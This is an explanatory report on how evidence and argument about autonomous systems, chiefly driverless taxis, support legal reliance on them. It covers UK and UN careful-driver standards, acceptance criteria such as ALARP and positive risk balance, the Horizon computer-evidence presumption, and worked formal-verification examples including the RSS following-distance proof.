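# Trustworthiness and assurance of autonomous systems as a basis for legal reliance on them

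## What trust, assurance and legal reliance mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that plan their own routes, and software agents that write and run code. Anyone who permits, deploys or uses such a system therefore needs another reason to expect it to behave acceptably. Assurance is justified confidence, built from evidence and argument, that a system has the properties people claim for it. Reliance means acting on the expectation that the system will perform, and it becomes legal reliance where the law treats that expectation as reasonable or gives it effect. For example, someone who reads a novel in the driving seat while the car drives is relying on the car. Whether they have committed an offence if the car runs a red light is a question about legal reliance.

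### What changes when nobody directs each action

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes automation from autonomy by how a system handles the unexpected. A washing machine runs the programme its designers wrote, whereas a driverless car has to respond sensibly to a mattress in the road, though no engineer wrote a rule for mattresses. People buy autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for in advance. In conventional engineering, engineers break a broad aim into precise requirements, testers check each one, and the combined results support a conclusion about the aim. When a system has learned its behaviour from examples, the aim may stay vague and the training data serve as part of the specification, so the test results give weaker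 support for such a conclusion.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe how users hand over first control and then rule-following as machines become more autonomous. The user of a hammer controls it completely and decides whether to obey the rules about what it may be used for. The user of a more complex machine gives up some control but still decides whether to obey the rules. A self-driving car must obey traffic law itself, so its user has to hand over the rule-following too.

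They also distinguish the level of autonomy (how far a system can manage without a person) from its scope (how many jobs it does that way). Widening the scope can lower the level, since the extra jobs may still need a human. The legally important step on their scale is between partial autonomy, where the operator must watch and be ready to intervene immediately, and conditional autonomy, where the operator may look away but must respond to a request.

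The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets nearly the same boundary. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that steers itself well but needs its driver to keep watching the road falls outside the definition. Engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) for hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions, such as place, speed and weather, in which it is designed to work. The Act similarly requires an official authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself.

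Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Dstl points out that a person who willingly uses a machine to hurt someone is responsible for the result, but it is much less clear who is responsible when a system under human oversight causes the same harm and the overseer did not intend it. The cause of an action can matter as much as the action. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because speeding seemed the only way to avoid a crash. Responsibility might lie with whoever supplied the map in the first case, and with whoever decided how the car should weigh the law against a collision in the second.

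### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are different things, though everyday speech treats them as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the one who might be trusted. Reliance is something people do. For the philosopher Richard Holton, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, which a person can do while having doubts.

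People can rely on things they distrust. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) gives the example of online privacy policies. Users don't trust a company that they know may change its policy and sell their data, but they click "agree" anyway because the service is too useful to give up.

Surveys of AI use show the same gap. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, of whom 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 73% of programmers who work with AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. Yet in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 7% of the 14,304 people who answered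 the question about trust would trust AI for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify the output. On most philosophers' accounts that is barely trust, because trusting involves accepting some vulnerability and people trust less the more they check.

The opposite mistake is to trust a system that does not deserve it, as happened in the British Post Office case. Prosecutors used records from Horizon, an error-prone Fujitsu computer system in Post Office branches, to wrongly convict hundreds of branch managers and staff, as Computer Weekly reports. Horizon was accounting software with little or no autonomy, but the rule of evidence behind the convictions is relevant here. Until 2000, according to the Law Gazette, anyone who used computer evidence in an English court had to show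 that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, concluded that it served "no useful purpose". Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* explains. This presumption let prosecutors rely on Horizon's records without first providing any assurance of the system, and accused branch managers were poorly placed to find evidence against it. The Ministry of Justice has since consulted on reform, while warning that a duty to prove every device sound could slow cases down. The presumption still stood in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords called it an "absurdity", according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

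Many philosophers think machines cannot be trusted in the full sense. Annette Baier distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. Others treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying is low, which fits machines easily but loses the distinction between trust and reliance. Devitt suggests avoiding the dispute by using an account from management research, in which trust depends on competence and integrity. The machine can supply the competence and the organisation behind it the integrity. The UK Parliament took a similar approach to self-driving vehicles. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The rules must aim to ensure that this entity is of good repute, in good financial standing and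 competent.

### Assurance and its neighbours

The specification for an imaginary driverless shuttle on a hospital site requires it to stop short of an adult-sized dummy when travelling at 20 km/h. Verification is checking the shuttle against that specification, in this case by putting out the dummy and confirming that the shuttle stops. Validation is checking that a shuttle built to this specification is safe and suitable in its real use. A shuttle that passes every verification test can still fail validation because the specification itself may be wrong, for example if it doesn't account for people who use wheelchairs or step out from behind ambulances.

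Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. If the regulations never mention wheelchairs, the body can properly certify a shuttle that is bad at detecting them. This is a real concern because they found that most standards existing in 2020 had little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. Insurance, by contrast, pays out after an accident and does not directly show that accidents are unlikely.

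Assurance combines verification and validation results with evidence about how the developer works into an argument, usually called an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. Dstl adds that the argument also needs negative evidence, which the team should gather by trying to make the system misbehave, and that a team that finds nothing probably has not looked hard enough.

Assurance gives a degree of confidence in an outcome, whereas a guarantee promises that outcome. A fatal accident can still follow an honest, well-argued assurance case. Dstl jokes that "quality assurance" should be called "ensurance" because it guarantees that people followed the process. A promise of compensation from an insurer or seller does not make failure less likely.

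How much confidence is enough depends on exposure as well as the failure rate. Suppose the shuttle fails dangerously once in every million hours. In a trial, ten shuttles running 100 hours each total 1,000 hours, so the chance of a dangerous failure is about one in a thousand. Five thousand shuttles running 3,000 hours a year each total 15 million hours, so about fifteen dangerous failures can be expected each year. Evidence that would satisfy a reasonable person about the trial would therefore give little assurance about the fleet, even though the design is the same.

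### Why trustworthiness has no single score

Trustworthiness covers a bundle of qualities, and the lists vary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, includes most of the usual ones:

- reliability, performing as required without failure for a given time under given conditions;
- robustness, keeping up that performance across a variety of circumstances, including uses nobody first had in mind;
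- safety, not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions;
- security, withstanding attack and unauthorised use, and resilience, returning to normal after an unexpected adverse event;
- accountability, having someone who answers for outcomes, which presupposes transparency about the system and its outputs;
- explainability and interpretability, being able to learn how the system reached a decision and what its output means for the user;
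- privacy, and fairness with harmful bias under control.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* and found many more qualities, from maintainability to beneficence. Some authors have tried to reduce the number. Devitt puts reliability and accuracy at the centre and treats adaptability as a higher-order reliability, like that of a rescue dog digging through an avalanche unlike anything in its training. This works quite well for adaptability, but it is harder to see how accountability could be a kind of reliability, because accountability depends on what people and institutions do after something goes wrong.

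An average score across several qualities can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose an assessor marks two vehicles out of ten on five qualities. The first gets 8 for everything. The second gets 10 for four qualities and 0 for security, because anyone with a laptop can take over the steering. Both average 8, but the second should not be on the road. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests using the lowest mark instead of the average. That would expose the security failure, but it still requires a common scale, and there isn't one. Failures per hour can be counted, whereas Chance and colleagues list robust methods for assessing qualities such as fairness and beneficence as a challenge still to meet.

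The qualities can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and an organisation may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose decisions people can interpret. The right balance depends on the use and on whose interests are at stake, so weighting the qualities always involves a value judgement. A useful claim of trustworthiness therefore specifies which quality the system has, under what conditions and for what use.

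### Who relies, and on what

Four parties rely on an autonomous system, at different times and with very different access to the evidence. The first is the authority that permits its use. Under the 2024 Act this is the Secretary of State, a government minister, who may authorise a vehicle only if satisfied that it can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in at least some circumstances. The minister has to depend heavily on evidence from the company that built the vehicle.

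The operator that deploys the system relies on it day to day. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the UK Parliament provided for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. An operator may have bought the vehicles from someone else and know less than the regulator about how they work, but it will usually be the first to notice when they start behaving oddly.

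Most users who hand over control to the car will never read a safety case. They have the permission, the instructions and their own experience of the car to go on, and that experience can mislead them. The discussion of users and operators covers experiments on overtrust.

The court decides afterwards whether the other three relied on the machine reasonably. In doing so it may rely on the machine too, because a driverless car's log is computer evidence. On the face of it, the court would presume that the computer was working properly, as courts wrongly did in the Horizon cases.

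Pedestrians and other bystanders are not on this list. Chance and colleagues rightly count "unintended users" among those with a stake in a system's trustworthiness, but a pedestrian has usually not decided to rely on the car; the other parties made that decision for them.

### Three legal roles for assurance

A law can make assurance a condition of authorisation. Under the 2024 Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and the minister must judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The minister can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the test. None of these provisions had come into force by 12 June 2026.

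It can also be evidence of due care. Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by taking less care than a reasonable one would have taken in the same position. Product liability makes the producer, and in many places the seller, liable for harm that a defective product causes. Product liability is often strict, meaning that it requires no proof of fault and that having been careful is no defence, though disputes over whether a design was defective can still raise questions of reasonable care.

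A developer facing a negligence claim will want to show that it looked for hazards and dealt with them, and a dated safety case records that work. Chance and colleagues describe UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of fully automated vehicles, as closer to a standard of care than to a certification procedure. A safety case can also help the claimant if it shows that the developer identified a hazard and did nothing about it.

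The third role is to justify moving responsibility from one party to another. Under the 2024 Act, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle and in position to take control while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity ends if the car issues a demand to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the resulting offence comes from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not respond. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk. A defendant who claims it must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

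The immunity depends on the authorisation, so the user never has to examine the evidence behind it. The UK Parliament provided that if the minister suspends the authorisation, a user who drives off "in reliance on the authorisation" and could not reasonably be expected to know of the suspension keeps the immunity. These rules concern offences and penalty charges, and do not determine who compensates a pedestrian whom the car injures.

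## Deciding what has to be shown and how safe is safe enough

A testable safety claim specifies the system, its operational design domain (ODD), the harms that count, the comparator (what the system must match or beat) and the confidence required. Nobody can test the claim "our taxis are safe", because it leaves open what would count against it.

A hypothetical fleet of 200 driverless taxis covers 10 million miles a year in one city where it never snows. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and one injury crash per million miles. Human drivers covering as many miles a year as the fleet would then have about ten injury crashes a year and one fatal crash every ten years.

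### Writing the claim

The company that runs the fleet might claim, "On the city's mapped streets, at up to 40 mph and in any weather except fog, taxis running version 4 of our software have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same conditions, and we are 95% confident of it." Dropping any part of that sentence would make the claim easier to evade.

The software version matters because an update can change how every taxi drives. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, decides whether to release a new version. Each decision covers one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform, for one use. Comparisons between the taxis and human drivers also have to cover the same conditions. If the human figure includes driving on ice in other cities, taxis that operate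 only in a warm city will look safer because of the weather.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists deaths, injuries, collisions and impact energy as possible measures of harm and lets the manufacturer choose. None of these would count a taxi that stops in a junction and holds up an ambulance. Waymo therefore sets separate target rates for improper stops and for strandings, where staff have to retrieve the car. At 95% confidence, a fleet no better than human drivers would pass the company's test at most one time in twenty.

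The assumed human rates are round numbers, and official figures can be stricter. EU rules on automated vehicles give an example threshold of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which the JRC traces to aggregated European accident data. At an average of 20 mph, the fleet would drive for 500,000 hours a year, so the threshold would allow one death every twenty years. That is half the assumed human rate, or slightly less, since a fatal crash can kill more than one person. Because the threshold is set per hour, it is three times as lenient per mile at 20 mph as at 60 mph, allowing one death per 200 million miles rather than one per 600 million.

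A citywide total is too coarse for engineers to test against. *ISO 21448* is the standard for hazards that arise from the design's limitations rather than from broken parts. Under it, developers break the overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of situation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains. If the taxis make 500,000 turns across oncoming traffic each year, the company might allow one injury crash a year for those turns and test for a rate below one in 500,000. The JRC warns against simply adding up the risks that remain, because many of them arise in rare conditions.

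### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is the threshold a system must meet before anyone accepts its risk. The most general one is absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, start from the usual engineering definition of risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They point out that "safe" can mean no risk at all in everyday speech, whereas engineers mean that the remaining risk is tolerable. A law that used the everyday meaning could keep every automated vehicle off the road, because driving always carries some risk.

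Someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. An industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and acceptable if the developing company accepts it and it also meets legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that this seems to give developers "an outsized vote". UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles set a more definite standard. Nolte and colleagues report that both call risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competent and careful human driver. For the taxi fleet, these rules turn the moral question into a comparison with such a driver.

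Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo's reviewers consider together before a release, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. They believe that nobody can yet combine all these risks into one number, so the decision rests partly on judgement. Their paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell from it how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

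Another criterion is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose the fleet has eight injury crashes a year and could avoid two of them with better side sensors, which cost $1,000 a car and last four years. Fitting all 200 cars costs $200,000 and prevents eight crashes over four years, or $25,000 for each one. Under ALARP the company should fit the sensors, even though its taxis already have fewer crashes than human drivers. If the sensors cost $1 million a car, each prevented crash would cost $25 million and the company could reasonably refuse. For prices in between, somebody has to decide how much preventing an injury is worth.

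A very unsafe system can satisfy ALARP if its makers cannot practicably make it safer. Risk assessors therefore often combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes schemes in which assessors may accept risks within a certain band only if those risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

Positive risk balance means fewer harms overall than human driving. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks for Automated* (2023), this criterion has been gaining attention, and a planned international standard draws on a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. The fleet seems to pass, with eight injury crashes a year against ten for human drivers.

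Suppose an autonomous system prevents two injury crashes a year but has a fatal crash every five years, where human drivers would have one every ten. It then adds an average of 0.1 fatal crashes a year, so the overall balance is positive only if a fatal crash counts for less than 20 injury crashes. Crash statistics cannot determine how much a fatal crash should count. *Risk Management Core* (2023) raises the same difficulty more generally. Some criteria count deaths per year, while others count severe accidents or use an overall balance, and comparing a system's remaining risk with all of them is not straightforward.

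### The competent and careful driver

The crash rate for human drivers overall includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Suppose human drivers in the city have ten injury crashes in ten million miles, and drunk, distracted or drowsy drivers cover one million of those miles but have four of the crashes. Everyone else has six crashes in nine million miles, or about 6.7 per ten million. The fleet's rate of eight per ten million is therefore lower than the human average but higher than the rate for careful drivers.

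Regulators have mostly chosen a careful human driver as the benchmark. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted draft global rules that require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). UN News (2026) described the same benchmark in June.

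The UK reverses the adjectives to "careful and competent", with no obvious difference in meaning. The 2024 Act's principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The British standard therefore combines the careful driver with a positive risk balance. In a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government proposed setting the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher.

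Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Others, including developers, replied that nobody had defined a higher standard and that pursuing one would delay the benefits. The delay argument has some force. If the city keeps the fleet off the road for a year while engineers reduce its crashes from eight a year to six, human drivers covering the same miles will have ten crashes that year instead of the fleet's eight. The argument is weaker if engineers could make the improvement in a month, or if early crashes turn the public against the technology.

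The public also needs to know what the phrase means. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, reports that people in the government's workshops often found the benchmark ambiguous. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver.

#### Reference-driver models

Engineers can make the standard precise by modelling the driver as a computer program, then putting the model and the ADS through the same simulated situations and comparing the results. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says such a model should notice a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily violent response, and should use every available manoeuvre to prevent or soften a collision.

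UN Regulation 157 contains two such models, both of which can only brake. The first uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second uses fuzzy logic to grade the danger instead of applying a single cut-off, so it can start braking early and gently.

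Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly, taken from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. They reconstructed each event, replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response, and compared the results. The threshold model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three events where they had avoided a collision. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than they had, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

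Every human in this sample had avoided a crash, so neither model could have had fewer crashes than the humans, and the threshold model might have compared better in a sample that included human failures. Even so, the result matters for approval because regulators can use the models to decide which crashes a human could have prevented. If an ADS had the same three crashes, they would count as unpreventable under the threshold model.

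Even a realistic model has a narrower use than its name suggests. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its computer model predicted a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. On those figures, the human driver would have hit the child with more than five times the energy.

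The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked instead whether the taxi had "exercised appropriate caution", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, similarly argues in Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* that a careful person who sees double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children will slow down before any child runs out. Waymo's comparison may well show that the taxi reacted faster than a person would have at 17 mph, but it doesn't show that 17 mph was a careful speed.

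#### Behaviour-based rules

The alternative is to describe what careful drivers do and check whether the vehicle does it. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that virtual tests concentrate too much on avoiding collisions, and they propose a framework that also covers wider driving behaviour. The UK's ten draft principles take this approach. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and staying within the vehicle's design limits. British driving-test officials have already adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners to machines. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

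The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. British deployments are too small to produce enough data, local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and crash statistics only become available after the minister has had to decide. These are good reasons not to rely on a number at the point of authorisation. The government has less support for its belief that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. People who have the skills measured by a driving test tend to have many untested ones too, whereas a machine might signal perfectly and keep its distance but still fail to recognise a person in a dinosaur costume.

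#### What the UN draft guidance leaves open

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, wording proposed for the UN's draft guidance treats the careful driver as a "general concept" and expects manufacturers to explain how they define and apply it, allowing for national differences. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, and no approach counts as better than another. If they use data about human drivers, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately. The UK had proposed similar wording in May 2026. The guidance was still a draft, with possible adoption in March 2027, as of the September 2026 meeting covered by GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

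The manufacturer of the taxis could therefore write its own definition of a careful driver and report that the taxis meet it. The authority would have to judge whether the definition was any good.

### When the average hides who gets hurt

Suppose that of the ten injury crashes human drivers would have, eight hurt people in vehicles and two hurt pedestrians. The taxi fleet has four of each. Total crashes fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian crashes double. Total crashes could also fall while crashes in one poorly lit district rose, if the taxis did very well downtown.

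Someone who cares only about total harm should accept this, since fewer people get hurt. The objection is that pedestrians did not choose the taxis and now bear more of the danger so that passengers can bear less. The UK government seems to share this objection, as its consultation says overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. But its draft principle is weaker, saying that developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which could allow a proportionate one. The principle also concerns groups of road users, so people in the badly served district would have to rely on other principles.

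In practice the trade-off may not arise. The UK government cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the US up to January 2025. The research found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than with human drivers, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. This is one company's record, but it suggests that a fleet can make all three groups safer at once.

A stricter rule for the example fleet would set a limit for each group and district as well as for the total, but the crash counts for each would be tiny. If the taxis' true rate is two pedestrian crashes a year, the same as for human drivers, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven. A regulator who suspended the fleet after a single bad year would often be reacting to chance, but waiting for certainty would leave pedestrians at risk for years. Near-misses and simulated crashes can give an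 earlier warning.

### When the average hides strange mistakes

A system can have far fewer crashes than people do and still make mistakes that no careful driver would make. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over this rule (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had finished a software fix a year earlier, but the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The query is not a finding that the vehicles are defective, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

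Crash rates are a poor way to detect this sort of fault. If the example fleet met 20,000 stopped school buses a year and illegally passed one in a thousand, it would make 20 illegal passes, quite possibly without hurting anyone. The fault would not show up in the fleet's injury figures until a vehicle hit a child.

*Pass-Fail Criteria* puts prescriptive tests before the risk assessment, so a system that breaks one of the prescribed rules fails, however good its average performance. Favarò and colleagues likewise reject the choice between overall statistics and good behaviour in single events, and say a developer needs both. SAE, an engineering standards body, gives risk more weight. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's proposal for the UN guidance, under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity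 within the ODD made it one.

One argument against strict rules is that human mistakes are strange too, and we are merely used to them. Some people drive drunk, which an automated taxi will never do. Another argument is that any fleet will break some traffic rule over 10 million miles, so no fleet would pass if every breach were disqualifying. Absolute tests therefore make most sense for a short list of rules, such as stopping for school buses, where a breach is easy to identify and the harm is rare but severe.

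### When the company chooses its own comparator

A company that picks its own benchmark can pick an easy one without falsifying anything. The fleet's owner could compare its taxis with all drivers, including drunk ones, or use crash rates from a more dangerous city. It could also use the slower of the two UN driver models, or test several benchmarks and publish the one its taxis beat.

Setting one official benchmark would prevent some of this, but Olleja and colleagues' results show the danger of choosing the wrong one. Developers might also tune their systems to the official model's quirks. The UK draft takes a middle course by leaving the method open but saying that any human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. These conditions would exclude data from the drunk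 drivers and the dangerous city.

The company could still try several benchmarks, so the authority should also make it commit to its data, driver model and thresholds before it sees the results. It would also help to require both a reference-driver comparison and a behavioural assessment, because each may reveal weaknesses in the other. Favarò and colleagues accept that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but want agreement first on what to measure. Until those benchmarks are agreed, a claim that the fleet matches a careful driver means little unless the company also publishes how it defines a careful driver.

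## Verifying the design with proofs, robustness tests and run-time monitors

A developer that has written down what its system must do can check the design before any vehicle goes on the road. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property in every situation the model covers. A test covers only one situation, so even ten thousand passes don't prove that the system will pass the next test. Proofs work well for rules about when to brake or turn, but badly for software that has learned to recognise people from photographs. Developers therefore also test the learned parts and add monitors that check the system while it runs.

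### Checking a decision rule

Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at traffic lights to turn across oncoming traffic. Its rule is to start the turn if the light is green and the oncoming lane is clear. The engineers want to show that it never starts a turn while someone is on the pedestrian crossing in the side street.

A model checker is a program that works through every situation the model allows. Here it needs four yes-or-no facts: whether the light is green, whether the oncoming lane is clear, whether someone is on the crossing, and whether the taxi is already turning. These give 16 combinations. Starting with a waiting taxi, the model checker follows every possible change, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and checks each step against the property. It reaches a situation with a green light, a clear lane and a person on the crossing. The rule starts the turn anyway, so the model checker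 reports that sequence as a counterexample.

The engineers add "and the crossing is clear" to the rule, and the check passes. If they then check a stronger requirement, that the taxi is never turning while someone is on the crossing, it fails because a pedestrian can step out after the turn has begun. They need another rule for stopping halfway. They should also check that the taxi eventually turns if its path stays clear, since a taxi that never moves would pass both safety checks.

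The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so 30 facts give about a billion, and speeds and distances can take infinitely many values. A theorem prover avoids listing cases by reasoning from the rule itself. In the taxi example, the original property holds at the start because the taxi is waiting. If it has held up to some moment, the next step cannot break it, because the only step that starts a turn requires a clear crossing. By induction, the property holds after any number of steps, however many lanes or pedestrians there are. A person often has to find the key idea for the proof, and software then checks every line.

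In both methods, "the crossing is clear" means that the taxi's data show a clear crossing. Fisher, Dennis and colleagues account for this limit by verifying the decision-making layer separately from perception. They prove what the system will choose given its record of the world, and leave the accuracy of that record to other methods, mainly testing. This makes the proof manageable, because the decision layer can be a short set of explicit rules, while the perception layer may contain millions of learned numbers. The separation could also help settle responsibility after an accident. If the taxi hits someone on the crossing and the proof of its decision rule is sound, investigators can focus on whether the cameras failed to detect the person and whether the installed software matched the verified rule.

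### A following distance worked in full

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, also separate sensing errors from planning errors. At the driving-technology company Mobileye, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules precise enough for mathematical proof. RSS is an attempt to express the legal duty of care mathematically. The aim is that the car never causes a crash and leaves room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if its neighbour swerves.

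The RSS rule for following another car in the same lane sets a minimum gap, d:

d = vr·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (vr + a·ρ)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, bmin is the minimum braking it will apply afterwards, and bmax is the front car's maximum braking. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the rear car does not have to predict the front driver's intentions, because the formula assumes the worst case.

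Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The calculation then goes as follows:

- While responding, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 m/s.
- Braking from 16 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 16²/8 = 32 metres.
- The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops after 15²/16 = 14.06 metres.
- The gap must cover the difference, which is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

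*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying this rule never collide in its model. While the gap is at least d, the model lets both cars accelerate or brake freely within their limits. When the gap is smaller than d, the rear car must brake at bmin or harder until it stops.

The proof, again by induction, shows that after every step the rear car could brake at bmin from then on and stop no further along the road than the front car would if it braked at bmax. In the worked example, d is just large enough. After the worst possible half-second, the gap has shrunk to 24.4 metres and the front car, now doing 11 m/s, will travel another 7.6 metres, which leaves the rear car exactly the 32 metres it needs to stop.

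The proof covers every way of driving within those limits, so its guarantee holds for any controller that a developer shows to stay within them. Strauss and Mitsch built controllers this way and translated them into Python with a verified compiler, so that the safety proof also covered the code.

The guarantee still depends on the assumed values. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, it needs a gap of 36.4 metres instead of 25.7. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps the original gap when an assumption is wrong and responds in the worst way the model allows.

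| What differs from the assumptions | Measured gap needed | Impact speed if the measured gap is 25.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7 m | No impact |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m | 8.0 m/s (18 mph) |
| Sensor overstates the gap by 3 m | 28.7 m | 4.9 m/s (11 mph) |
| Front car hits something and stops dead | 39.8 m | 10.6 m/s (24 mph) |

None of these crashes would reveal a mistake in the proof, because it never covered those cars.

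Somebody therefore has to choose the assumed values, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to settle them with regulators early on. A company that assumes braking of 4 m/s² will let its taxis follow more closely than one that assumes 3, and both can truthfully say they have proved their rule. The larger gap isn't necessarily better, because it takes up road space and tempts other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. Choosing bmin is partly a matter of measuring brakes and roads and partly a decision about how much risk is acceptable. An authority could easily miss that decision if the company presented bmin only as an input to a theorem.

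### Components that learn from data

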